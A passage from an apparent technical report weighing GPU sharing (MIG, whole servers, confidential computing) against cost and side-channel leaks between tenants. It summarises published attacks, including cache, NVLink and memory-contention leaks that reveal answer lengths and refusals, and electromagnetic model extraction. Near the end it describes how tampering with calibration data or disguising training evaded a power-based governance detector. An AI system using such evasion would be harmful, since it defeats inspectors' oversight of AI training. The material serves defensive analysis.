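| B200 (148 SMs) | Two instances of 70 SMs | 140 | 5.4% |

The B200 figures come from *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which cites NVIDIA's documentation. NVIDIA also lets operators split a B200 into seven instances, but its table gives no SM count for that case. If instances consist of whole pairs of SMs, as on earlier GPUs, seven equal instances can have at most 20 SMs each, so at least 8 of the B200's 148 SMs would again be idle.

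The leftover SMs work, but MIG switches them off so that every GPU of the same model can offer the same instance sizes, as Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*. An H200, which has the same chip design as the H100, contains eight groups of 18 SMs, or 144 in all. Manufacturing defects make some unusable, so NVIDIA sells the GPU with 132. Which 12 are missing differs from chip to chip, so the instance sizes must fit the chip whose missing SMs are placed least favourably.

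The 64-SM instance occupies four groups of 18 SMs and is sized for two missing SMs in each, which leaves 4 × 16 = 64. The 60-SM instance occupies the other four groups and is sized for the case where all 12 missing SMs are among its 72. On one chip that Fan and colleagues examined, the 64-SM instance's groups had 68 working SMs, so MIG disabled four of them.

The same reasoning would explain why the smallest instance has 16 SMs, although Fan and colleagues do not discuss that case. They mapped 28 H200s, and on every one at least seven of the eight groups had 16 or more working SMs. The remaining group was sometimes much smaller, with only 10 SMs on one chip. If each small instance takes one group, 16 SMs is the largest instance size that would let all 28 chips hold seven instances. Fitting instance sizes to each chip would recover some SMs, but the size of a tenant's instance would vary from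 one server to the next.

Counting SMs can overstate the loss for a language model, because memory speed usually limits decode. In Schieffer and colleagues' measurements, each of the seven small instances read memory at 406 GiB a second (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte). That totals 2,842 GiB a second, 10.5 percent less than the undivided GPU's 3,175. The loss of memory space was larger, at 18.5 percent, because the instances had 11 GiB each, or 77 of the GPU's 94.5 GiB. In the formula for capacity, *a* for this division is about 0.10 if memory speed limits the tenants' programs and 0.15 if the SMs do.

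### Rounding up to a fixed size

Suppose a tenant needs 30 percent of a GPU's SMs and 30 percent of its memory. On both the A100 and the H100, the instance with two SM slices is slightly too small, so the tenant has to take the one with three:

| Resource | Needed | Two-slice instance | Three-slice instance | Share of the three-slice instance unused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SMs, A100 (40 GB) | 32.4 | 28 | 42 | 23% |
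| Memory, A100 (40 GB) | 11.8 GiB | 9.6 GiB | 19.5 GiB | 40% |
| SMs, H100 (80 GB) | 39.6 | 32 | 60 | 34% |
| Memory, H100 (80 GB) | 23.8 GiB | 19.6 GiB | 39.5 GiB | 40% |

The larger loss is in memory because a three-slice instance takes four of the eight memory slices. Two such instances use all the memory, so a third tenant needs another GPU. Three tenants would fit on one GPU and use 90 percent of it if they could share it freely, but only two fit with MIG, and they use 60 percent. MIG therefore achieves 0.67 times the utilization of free sharing, and the provider needs 50 percent more GPUs.

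Rounding wastes even more capacity when a tenant needs a lot of memory but little compute, because MIG offers the two only in fixed combinations. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter has about 15 GiB of weights. With another 10 GiB for its KV cache, it needs the H100's three-slice instance, which has 60 SMs. If 16 SMs are enough to handle its traffic, the other 44, or 73 percent, are idle. Schieffer and colleagues found that these fixed combinations often fit real applications badly. To run Llama 3 8B in the smallest instance, they had to store its weights at one byte each, which lowers the quality of the answers.

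Larger models fit even less well. *C2CServe* (2026) lists ways around the memory limit: storing weights less precisely, spreading the model over several instances or moving part of it to CPU memory. It concludes that companies rarely use MIG to serve language models in production. The losses described here therefore mainly affect providers of small models, which are also the models that Gu and colleagues could identify across partitions.

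Schieffer and colleagues propose that a program slightly too large for one instance on a Grace Hopper module could keep the excess in CPU memory instead of taking the next size. The link to CPU memory carries up to 450 gigabytes a second in each direction. This frees GPU capacity, but *PAGE404* showed that neighbours can detect reads from CPU memory on that same module. A provider that adopted the proposal might therefore create a leak while recovering unused capacity.

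MIG also lets an operator divide an instance's SMs again. A three-slice instance on an A100 can hold three programs with 14 SMs each, but they share the instance's memory and L2 cache. A provider could fill the unused SMs this way, but doing so would expose the tenants in that instance to each other's cache attacks. Green Contexts, a software feature, reserve SMs for a program in steps of eight on Hopper and later GPUs, so the tenant that needs 39.6 SMs could get 40 instead of 60. Green Contexts do not partition memory or the L2 cache either.

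Statistics from a provider's scheduler may not show rounding losses. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (Ting, Chou and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kubernetes places a job only where it finds an instance of exactly the requested size. The customer has already rounded up in the request, so the scheduler counts the whole instance as used.

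### Free slices that cannot form the next instance

The slices of an instance have to lie next to each other, as *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) explains, and each size can start only at certain positions. On a 40-gigabyte A100 the main rules are:

| Instance | SM slices | Memory slices | Possible starting positions |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| One-slice | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
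| Two-slice | 2 | 2 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Three-slice | 3 | 4 | 0, 4 |
| Four-slice | 4 | 4 | 0 |

*Managing Multi Instance GPUs for High Throughput and Energy Savings* (2025) gives an example in which two small instances occupy the first 10 gigabytes of a GPU's 40 gigabytes of memory. A new 20-gigabyte instance can only go at the end, which leaves a 10-gigabyte gap before it.

Fragmentation becomes a problem mostly when tenants leave. Suppose seven small tenants fill an A100 and all but two, A and B, finish their work:

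| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (memory only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the others leave | free | A | free | free | free | B | free | free |
| After moving A | free | free | free | free | free | B | A | free |

Five of the seven SM slices and six of the eight memory slices are free. A customer asks for a three-slice instance, which needs either positions 0 to 3 or positions 4 to 7. A blocks one range and B blocks the other, so the provider has to turn the customer away or use another GPU. The GPU has room for only one two-slice instance, at position 2. If the provider moves A to position 6, the first four positions are free and even a four-slice instance fits.

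Ting and colleagues measure this condition with a score:

fragmentation = 1 − average of (possible placements / placements that the free slices would allow without the rules)

The score is one minus the average, across instance sizes, of the fraction of placements that are possible. Before the move, all five one-slice placements and one of the two two-slice placements are possible, but neither of the two larger sizes fits, even though enough slices are free. The average is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375, so the score is 0.625. After the move, every fraction is 1 and the score is 0, although the number of free slices is the same.

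Their scheduler reduces fragmentation by choosing positions carefully, repartitioning idle slices and moving running jobs. They tested it on one server with four A100s, where each job ran one of four language models with 1.7 to 13 billion parameters. Repartitioning on demand cut the average wait for an instance by at least 30 percent compared with fixed partitions. Moving jobs cut running time by more than 10 percent when new jobs arrived slowly and by more than 6 percent when they arrived faster. With all three techniques enabled, combined waiting and running time was 13 to 35 percent lower than with a scheduler that put each job in the first place it fitted and never repartitioned slices or moved jobs.

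Part of these gains comes from less competition for the bus rather than from recovered capacity, because the scheduler also spreads jobs over the four GPUs. The bus mattered more than usual because some models did not fit in their instances and kept some of their weights in CPU memory. Ting and colleagues do not report what share of the slices fragmentation left idle. The shorter waits show that fixed partitions delayed jobs, but not how many GPUs a provider would save.

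Published descriptions differ on how disruptive repartitioning is. Pavlidakis and colleagues write that it resets the whole GPU and takes hundreds of milliseconds. Ting and colleagues describe replacing idle instances on A100s without disturbing the neighbours. According to NVIDIA's guide, turning MIG on requires a reset on the A100 but not on the H100, so the reset probably applies to that step rather than to every change of partitions. An instance still has to be idle before the provider can replace it.

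Moving a job temporarily takes extra capacity, because the scheduler starts a copy elsewhere before it stops the original. The move may also help an attacker, because the copy has to load its model again, and the leaks through the last-level TLB and the driver revealed the most during program startup.

### Slices that a busy neighbour cannot borrow

An instance keeps its SMs and its share of memory bandwidth even when its tenant is idle. For example, a GPU running a language model with 8 billion one-byte parameters has to read all 8 gigabytes of weights to generate each token for a single user. At the bandwidths Schieffer and colleagues measured, the smallest H100 instance could read the weights at most 54 times a second, and the whole GPU about 426 times. If six of the seven tenants are idle, the seventh still gets no more than 54 tokens a second.

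| Tenants at work, out of seven | Memory speed available to them under MIG | Share of the undivided GPU's speed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 2,842 GiB/s | 90% |
| 4 | 1,624 GiB/s | 51% |
| 2 | 812 GiB/s | 26% |
| 1 | 406 GiB/s | 13% |

Under MPS, the active tenants could use nearly all of the undivided GPU's memory bandwidth. Time slicing would also give idle tenants' turns to the active ones, minus the time spent switching. A service with a queue of requests needs 426 tokens a second, which is more than a chatbot needs for one user reading at a normal pace.

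How often neighbours are idle depends on the service. *C2CServe* shows that hourly request rates fluctuate in an Alibaba production cluster with 59 active models. A provider that sized each model's instance for the model's busiest hour would leave part of the instance idle the rest of the time.

The value of borrowing also depends on how much faster a program runs with more slices. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested this in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*. The study is about small computers for cars and similar devices, but they ran the MIG experiments on an A100 because the smaller boards do not support MIG. With the image model ConvNeXt-Large, throughput rose linearly with the number of slices. For a program like this, an instance with three of seven slices has about 43 percent of the throughput of a full-size one, so more than half of the possible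 throughput is lost when the neighbour's slices are idle.

A full-size MIG instance was slightly slower than the same A100 without MIG. Martín and colleagues treat the difference as overhead and do not quantify it. At least part of it is probably because the instance has 10 fewer SMs than the full GPU. For a program whose speed is proportional to its number of SMs, that alone would reduce the speed by 9 percent.

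Another of their experiments points to a much smaller loss. For six image models, they looked for the highest rate at which every inference finished on time, first with the whole GPU and then with a three-slice instance. The last column assumes that two such instances can run side by side without slowing each other:

| Model | Whole GPU (inferences a second) | Three-slice instance (inferences a second) | Two instances relative to the whole GPU |
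|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ConvNeXt Base | 61 | 54 | 1.77 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 52 | 52 | 2.00 |
| MobileNetV2 | 147 | 123 | 1.67 |
| ResNet18 | 129 | 118 | 1.83 |
| ViT B 16 | 95 | 76 | 1.60 |
| ViT L 32 | 55 | 55 | 2.00 |

With 42 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) instead of 108, the models kept between 80 and 100 percent of their speed. Borrowing an idle neighbour's slices would therefore speed up such programs by at most 25 percent.

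ConvNeXt-Large reached 52 inferences a second in both arrangements, which is hard to reconcile with linear throughput. Martín and colleagues suggest that large models have enough parallel work to saturate the SMs, but a model that saturates its SMs should slow down when it has fewer of them. The two experiments also measured different things. The rates in the table depend on the slowest inferences, and occasional CPU delays could have limited both arrangements before the GPU did. If so, the table understates the throughput a larger instance could reach.

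Martín and colleagues then ran two copies of a model at once and counted inferences that missed their deadlines. For a medium-sized model, time slicing missed the most, MPS missed fewer and MIG missed hardly any. For a large model, MPS missed fewer than MIG, which missed some at high rates. For a small model, all three missed few. These counts don't compare throughput, because each arrangement had to keep up only with its own highest rate, and for some models MIG's was a fifth lower.

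The models in this comparison process images one at a time. A language-model service that batches many requests can use far more of a GPU, so its throughput would probably depend more on the size of its instance and fall further when it cannot use idle capacity from other instances.

### What MIG saves compared with a whole GPU for each job

All these losses are relative to tenants who share a GPU freely. Many providers would not let strangers do that, and the alternative is then a private GPU for each of them. Suppose each customer runs a model for which 16 SMs and 9 gigabytes of memory are enough:

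| Arrangement on 80-gigabyte H100s | Customers per GPU | SMs in use |
|---|---:|---:|
| A whole GPU each | 1 | 12% |
| MIG | 7 | 85% |
| Free sharing | 8 | 97% |

MIG serves six more customers than private GPUs would, but one fewer than free sharing would. Martín and colleagues' table shows a smaller gain from partitioning, with two instances that would do 1.6 to 2 times the work of a whole A100 running a single copy of the model.

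Schieffer and colleagues tested the sharing methods on a data-centre GPU with scientific programs, data analysis and language models, including Llama 3 8B. They found that MIG can significantly reduce the unused share of the GPU and improve both total throughput and energy use. MIG instances still slowed each other when the chip reached its power limit and lowered its clock speed, so a provider can't predict total throughput by adding up the speeds of instances tested one at a time.

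NVIDIA promises "maximum GPU utilization" with MIG on its product page. This is accurate for small jobs that would otherwise each hold a whole GPU, but not for tenants who could share freely. NVIDIA also suggests repartitioning by time of day, for example using seven instances for light inference during the day and a single large one for training at night. That recovers much of the idle capacity if demand follows a daily schedule and the daytime tenants can do without their instances at night. On an A100, the night-time job would still lack 10 SMs unless the operator also turned MIG off.

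Partitions can make some work faster on the newest GPUs. A B200 consists of two chips, each with its own memory, and Fan and colleagues measured 67 percent more delay when an SM read from the far chip's memory than from its own. Programs that stay on one chip avoid these slow reads. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* estimates the benefit for a short matrix multiplication. The undivided GPU finished eight groups of work in 29.0 microseconds and one chip finished four groups in 20.3, so two chips working separately would finish all eight 1.43 times as fast. The researchers could not run MIG itself, so they imitated an instance in software and assumed that the two halves would not slow each other. The work must also divide neatly between the chips. An instance that has half the SMs but still has to do the whole job is slower than the undivided GPU.

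## Giving each tenant a whole GPU or a whole server

A tenant with a whole GPU doesn't take turns on it or share its SMs with other tenants, which rules out most of the attacks on time slicing, MPS and MIG. But a server usually holds several GPUs, which are linked to one another and share main memory. Three research teams have used these connections to observe a program running on another GPU.

### Reading another GPU's cache over NVLink

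The GPUs in a server connect to the CPUs over a PCIe bus and can also connect directly to each other over NVLink. In the DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs and two CPUs, NVLink gives each GPU 160 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, which is about five times as much as PCIe offered. Models too large for one GPU need this speed because their parts constantly exchange intermediate results.

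NVLink also lets a program read another GPU's memory directly, and Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) used this for a cache attack on a DGX-1 in *Spy in the GPU-box*. They found that when a program on GPU B reads from GPU A's memory, the data goes into A's L2 cache, not B's. An attacker on B can therefore reserve memory on A and run Prime+Probe on A's cache. A read took about 630 clock cycles if the attacker's data was still in the cache and about 950 if another program had displaced it.

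In the main experiment, the victim ran one of six sample programs from NVIDIA's toolkit, such as a matrix multiplication or a histogram. The attacker recorded when the victim disturbed each of 256 cache sets, and a classifier identified the program in 99.91 percent of 7,200 test recordings. The signal is strong, but the classifier only had to distinguish six programs, the programs differ a great deal, and the machine was otherwise idle.

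In a smaller experiment, the victim trained a simple network with a hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. The attacker's average count of cache misses rose from 5,653 for the smallest layer to 10,197 for the largest. An attacker who had measured all four sizes beforehand could probably tell them apart, but Dutta and colleagues do not report how often a single recording was enough to identify the right size. They did not test language models.

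They report a covert channel speed of 3.95 megabytes a second, with 1.3 percent errors, using four cache sets in parallel. That unit is hard to reconcile with their timings. A P100 runs at about 1.5 billion clock cycles a second, so a receiver that takes one 630-cycle reading at a time on each set gets at most about 9.5 million bits a second, whereas 3.95 megabytes is nearly 32 million bits. If the figure is really in megabits, the capacity is about 3.6 million bits a second, still more than a hundred times that of the TLB channel between MIG instances.

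The attack only works if the attacker can reserve memory on the victim's GPU. Ordinary users may be able to do this on a server where everyone shares one operating system, as in many university clusters. A cloud that assigns each GPU to one customer's virtual machine would normally prevent the attack, because the attacker's virtual machine cannot access the victim's GPU. Dutta and colleagues did not test virtual machines.

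### Traffic on the link itself

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, measured traffic on NVLink instead of cache evictions. The attacker repeatedly times how long it takes to copy a small block of data over a link that the victim also uses. Even a 4-byte transfer by the victim lengthened the copy by more than 10 percent. Some of NVIDIA's performance counters provide a second signal because they add up the traffic of all programs using a link.

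The researchers tested a DGX-1 and Google Cloud machines with V100 GPUs, which are one generation newer than the DGX-1's. A covert channel based on the delays carried 70,590 bits a second with a 4.78 percent error rate on Google Cloud, and 60,710 with a 1.86 percent error rate on the DGX-1. The channel capacity formula, which accounts for errors, gives about 51,000 bits a second for Google Cloud and 52,600 for the DGX-1, so the DGX-1 channel could carry slightly more information despite its lower raw speed.

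For the side channel, the victim ran one of 18 applications (eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks) on two, four or eight GPUs. The table gives the F1 score of the best of three classifiers, in percent:

| GPUs used by the victim | DGX-1, timing only | DGX-1, timing and counters | Google, timing only | Google, timing and counters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 82.7 | 92.2 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
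| 4 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

Each application had only ten test recordings, so differences of a point or two mean little. The timing-only scores matter most in practice because an operator can block ordinary users from reading the counters. Limiting how often the attacker can read the counters worked less well. In a test where the victim rendered 50 characters from animated films in the 3D program Blender, an attacker limited to one reading a second still achieved an F1 score above 40 percent, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

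In all these tests, the attacker and victim ran under the same operating system. If they have separate virtual machines, the attacker can't send data over the victim's links, so the timing signal disappears. Zhang and colleagues still found a leak through the counters. They rented a machine with four V100s from Google and set up two virtual machines on it, each with two GPUs. While the victim rendered a character, a counter on one of the attacker's GPUs rose and fell with the traffic between the victim's two GPUs, although that traffic did not use the link between the virtual machines. A classifier identified the character with an F1 score of 88.57 percent. They do not explain how the counter picked up this traffic.

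The attacker needs a driver version that leaves the counters open. According to Zhang and colleagues, the major clouds let customers install any version in their own virtual machines, which is the weakness *Leaky DNN* exploited. But the researchers controlled the host of both virtual machines. They did not show that Google puts two customers on linked GPUs or leaves the links between such customers switched on. They also did not test NVSwitch, which connects the GPUs in A100 servers through switch chips. Encrypting the links would hide the data the GPUs send but not its timing.

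### Main memory shared by separate GPUs

GPUs without NVLink still use the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, by Song, Cao and colleagues, traces a leak to the IOMMU, which translates the memory addresses GPUs use and restricts each GPU to its permitted memory. The IOMMU caches recent translations and looks up missing ones in tables in main memory. A victim that writes to many different pages causes many lookups, which compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller.

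Several control experiments support this explanation. Writes at a constant 4 gigabytes a second lengthened the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds when spread over a large region, but hardly affected them when confined to a small one. This difference disappeared when the researchers switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on. In a server with two CPUs, each with its own memory controller, a victim on the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to reads that normally took 845, while a victim on the other controller added 0.3 nanoseconds.

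The researchers used a workstation and two servers, all with NVIDIA's professional RTX cards. In the attacks on language models, the victim kept part of its model in main memory. When the researchers fixed the length of each answer, the attacker's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. The attacker could therefore put the answers in almost the right order from shortest to longest, but did not necessarily know the exact number of tokens in each. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model generated answers without a fixed length.

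These figures also exclude runs in which the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. With the three larger models, the full attack worked in six of nine runs.

If a model's refusals are short, the length of an answer can reveal whether the model refused a request. The attacker detected refusals by the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) with 95.5 percent balanced accuracy. For the 14-billion-parameter version, two of three runs gave 65 and 82 percent, and the third failed. The method did not work on Mistral 7B, which refused only 2 of 22 problematic prompts and answered the others at length.

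A busy commercial service would probably not leak in this way. The signal appeared only when the victim wrote more than about 2 gigabytes a second to main memory without long interruptions. Requests a second or less apart appeared as one. When vLLM kept a KV cache in main memory, it wrote in short bursts, and the attacker did no better than guessing in any of four configurations.

The signal crossed between processes, Docker containers and Unix users. Virtual machines on the same CPU normally share memory controllers, so the signal could plausibly cross between them too, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

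The researchers tested two defences. One assigns tenants to separate memory controllers, which nearly eliminated the signal. The other has the victim write to the same amount of memory, about 256 megabytes, whatever it is doing. This cut the attacker's accuracy in telling two memory patterns apart from 96 to 47 percent, no better than chance. The extra writes use memory bandwidth, but the researchers did not measure how much this slows the victim.

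### What a whole server for each tenant costs

Renting each server to only one tenant removes all three leaks between strangers, although their servers still use the same data-centre network. With eight GPUs to a server, a tenant that needs *g* GPUs gets the next multiple of eight. The stranded share is

stranded share = 1 − g / (8 × ⌈g/8⌉)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. A tenant that needs three GPUs strands five, or 62.5 percent of its server. A tenant that needs 64 fills eight servers and strands none.

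Separating tenants by memory controller would close only the leak through main memory, but it would strand fewer GPUs. The middle column of this table assumes a server with two CPUs, each with its own memory controller and four GPUs, so that tenants rent GPUs in groups of four:

| GPUs needed | Stranded with whole GPUs | Stranded with half servers | Stranded with whole servers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
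| 0.4 | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 0% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 0% | 25% | 43.8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 64 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As with MIG partitions, rounding up wastes the largest share of capacity just above a boundary. When a tenant grows from eight GPUs to nine, the idle share of its allocation rises from zero to almost half.

The throughput lost by giving each tenant a whole server depends on which other tenants are waiting. Suppose each server has eight GPUs and every tenant needs three. Two tenants fit on a shared server, with two GPUs left idle, so the whole-server rule halves the useful work per server. If some tenants need only two GPUs, two three-GPU tenants and one two-GPU tenant can fill a shared server. Under the whole-server rule, those three tenants need three servers, so the useful work per server falls to a third of what sharing allows. A tenant can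 reduce the loss by running other work of its own on its spare GPUs, such as jobs that can wait.

If a provider rents out only whole eight-GPU servers, a customer who needs three GPUs pays for eight, which makes each useful GPU about 2.7 times as expensive. The provider could instead charge for three and keep other customers off the remaining five, but it would then have to recover the cost through its prices. A customer that needs 1,000 GPUs or more pays for at most seven extra, less than 1 percent of its total. The cost of this isolation therefore falls mainly on small customers, or on providers that specialise in them.

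Cloud providers rent out less than a full server. Song and colleagues write that providers rent individual GPUs to different customers, and Zhang and colleagues rented V100s from Google in machines with two, four and eight GPUs. But the size of a rental does not show whether another customer is using the rest of the server. The provider can leave it empty or keep it for the same customer, so a customer who rents only some of a server's GPUs has to ask the provider.

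Some of these leaks can be addressed without giving each tenant a whole server. Where the hardware allows it, a provider could switch off the NVLink connections between the GPUs of customers who don't trust each other. This should stop both NVLink attacks without slowing either customer, since they have no data to exchange. The attack on main memory can measure very little if a tenant keeps its model and KV cache in GPU memory. A whole server is still the more cautious choice because it also protects against undiscovered leaks between GPUs.

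### Radio emissions, which need no shared hardware

An attacker can pick up some signals without running a program on the victim's server. Parts of a GPU, such as its memory clock and voltage regulators, emit radio waves whose strength varies as the GPU reads and writes its memory. Each layer of a neural network uses memory differently, so the signal changes from layer to layer.

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal in an attack called ModelSpy. On five high-end consumer GPUs, the attack identified the number and types of layers with up to 97.6 percent accuracy, and settings such as the size of each layer with 94.0 percent. It worked with the antenna up to 6 metres away, and the researchers report that it also works through walls. Most of the attacks described so far pick a model from a list, but ModelSpy can reconstruct architectures that the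 attacker has never recorded. It does not recover weights or text.

Recovering weights has required much closer access. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two small computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, using a probe near the chip to record its electromagnetic emissions. A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results step by step. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight and predict how the emissions should vary from one input to the next. The attacker then compares the predictions for different guesses with the recordings, and the correct guess usually matches best.

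Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and preparing the data took another one or two days. The attack then needed five or six minutes per weight. It can work on many weights in parallel, so moderately sized networks are within reach of a well-funded attacker. At five minutes per weight, however, a language model with 8 billion parameters would take about 76,000 years of computing. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

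In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the close-range attack to Tensor Cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic in language models. They also detected emissions from an RTX 4090 running a language model, from a metre away and through glass. They call this part of their work exploratory, and it falls far short of stealing a complete model.

ModelSpy and BarraCUDA provide little evidence about attacks in a data hall full of GPUs. ModelSpy tested its attack under radio interference, but on consumer GPUs in ordinary computers. In a data hall, thousands of GPUs of the same type emit similar signals from inside metal racks, and a large model runs on several of them at once. An attacker would first have to separate the victim's signal from all the others. BarraCUDA assumes that the attacker can open the device, which a cloud customer cannot do. It attacked GPUs with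 one and eight SMs, while an H100 has 132, and the noise grows with the amount of work a chip does in parallel.

Providers can shield a room or its racks with metal, keep the public at a distance and control who enters. These measures cost money but don't reduce throughput, because every GPU can still run at full speed for any tenant.

The same kind of signal can help an inspector check that an operator runs only declared work, for example under an international agreement that restricts AI training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training, inference and other work on one H200 by its power draw, with 97 percent accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learned only from an H200's supply current during declared inference and idle time, then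 flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one GPU and one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. The inspector also has to supervise the initial recording to prevent tampering. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training completely and raised no alarm on declared work. An operator who could not tamper with the recording would have to make the current during training resemble that of declared work. Slowing the training or padding it with other work would use GPU time, though Kimpson did not measure how much a successful disguise would need.

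## Confidential computing: what encryption hides and what it costs

A tenant with a whole server does not share it with other tenants, but the provider still controls the machine. An administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the provider's software, can normally read everything in the server's memory, including prompts, answers and model weights. Confidential computing is a hardware mode designed to prevent this. NVIDIA also recommended it to Kim and colleagues for users worried about leaks between tenants, a separate problem that encryption alone does not solve.

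### Starting a protected virtual machine

Some Intel and AMD CPUs can run confidential virtual machines, whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the host's software never receives. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a protected session starts. The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode, and the GPU then loads only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Once the virtual machine is running, its driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt what they send each other.

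The next step is attestation, in which the hardware proves its identity and which software it is running. The GPU signs a report with a private key that NVIDIA built into the chip. A verification service compares this report and similar evidence from the CPU with known good values. The GPU runs the customer's kernels only after this check. The customer can then safely send secrets, such as the key that decrypts its model. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once at start-up and doesn't delay individual requests.

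The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so data passes through a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that both can access. The sender encrypts the data and writes it to the buffer, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. A counter changes with every message so that identical data encrypts differently each time, and a tag on each message lets the receiver detect tampering.

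### What NVIDIA encrypts on Hopper and Blackwell

The main difference between the two generations is in the links between GPUs:

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between GPUs, over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Protected, but encryption not specified | Encryption specified for the RTX PRO 6000 |

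On Hopper, NVIDIA lets a protected virtual machine use several GPUs only if it takes all eight in a server and the switches that connect them. No other tenant uses the links between these GPUs, but the links carry unencrypted data, which someone who managed to attach a probe could read.

NVIDIA's documents are less clear about GPU memory. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) says that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, encrypts data travelling to and from its memory chips, but does not say this about the H100 or the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for GPU memory without saying which models use them. Protection can also mean that the hardware blocks outside access to unencrypted memory. This would stop the host's software but not necessarily someone who opened the chip's package.

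### What a host or a neighbour can still observe

The host can't read the contents of a bounce buffer, but it can access the buffer, so it could see when data passes through and how much. Serving software normally copies the chosen tokens from the GPU to the CPU after every decode step. If a model handles one request at a time, the host could estimate the length of each answer by counting these copies. NVIDIA's documents do not report a test of this.

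The encryption adds little protection against neighbouring tenants. The confidential mode assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine, which rules out attacks that need a shared chip, but an ordinary virtual machine with its own GPU would be equally safe from them.

| Signal | What the confidential mode does |
|---|---|
| Performance counters | Disables them |
| Time slices, L2 cache and TLB | Keeps other tenants off the GPU |
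| Contention under MPS | NVIDIA did not support MPS in this mode in August 2025 |
| Leaks between MIG instances | Untested |
| Contention for the server's main memory | Untested |
| Timing and volume of transfers, as seen by the host | Leaves them observable |
| Radio emissions and power draw | Probably leaves them observable |

Disabling the counters goes further than NVIDIA's 2018 restriction, because even an administrator can no longer read them. A developer mode re-enables them, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a customer who checks attestation will notice.

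The timing functions in NVIDIA's programming library, which Kim and colleagues appear to have used to measure time slices, don't work in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this as a deliberate protection against timing attacks. However, NVIDIA says it may enable the functions in a future release, and programs can still read another clock on the GPU, so their absence is not a reliable defence.

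Bounce buffers could either weaken or strengthen the attack through main memory that Song and colleagues demonstrated between separate GPUs. Their signal depended on the victim's GPU writing to many different memory pages. With bounce buffers, the GPU may write to the same small region repeatedly, which produced almost no signal in their experiments. But the CPU then has to copy the data to its final place, which adds traffic to the memory controller.

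A GPU's emissions and power draw depend on the work it does, and encrypting transfers does not change that. Asad and Grunseid recorded 545 watts on a B200 in confidential-computing mode that handled 16 requests at once, 672 watts with 32 and 712 watts with 64. Anyone who can measure the GPU's power supply can therefore still tell roughly how busy it is. NVIDIA excludes what it calls sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the mode addresses.

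When Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss side channels, they mainly cover a server's remote-management controller, which might give technicians access to tenants' data if confidential-computing mode did not block it. They do not discuss contention for shared hardware.

### Why launches and transfers become slower

Encryption does not noticeably slow the arithmetic on the GPU, but it slows communication with the CPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same programs on the same B200 server with and without the confidential mode. Launching a kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because each command passes through an encrypted channel. If a program makes *n* launches for each decode step, the added time is roughly

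*n* × 12 microseconds

The serving program vLLM made about 185 launches per step when it ran the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. The added delay from these launches totals about 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured increase in step time from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. If a larger model or batch took 22 milliseconds per step, the same delay would add only about 10 percent.

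The formula gives a lower limit. In a test program that made 181 launches per step, the delay was 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per launch. On a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode, a single launch took about 31 microseconds.

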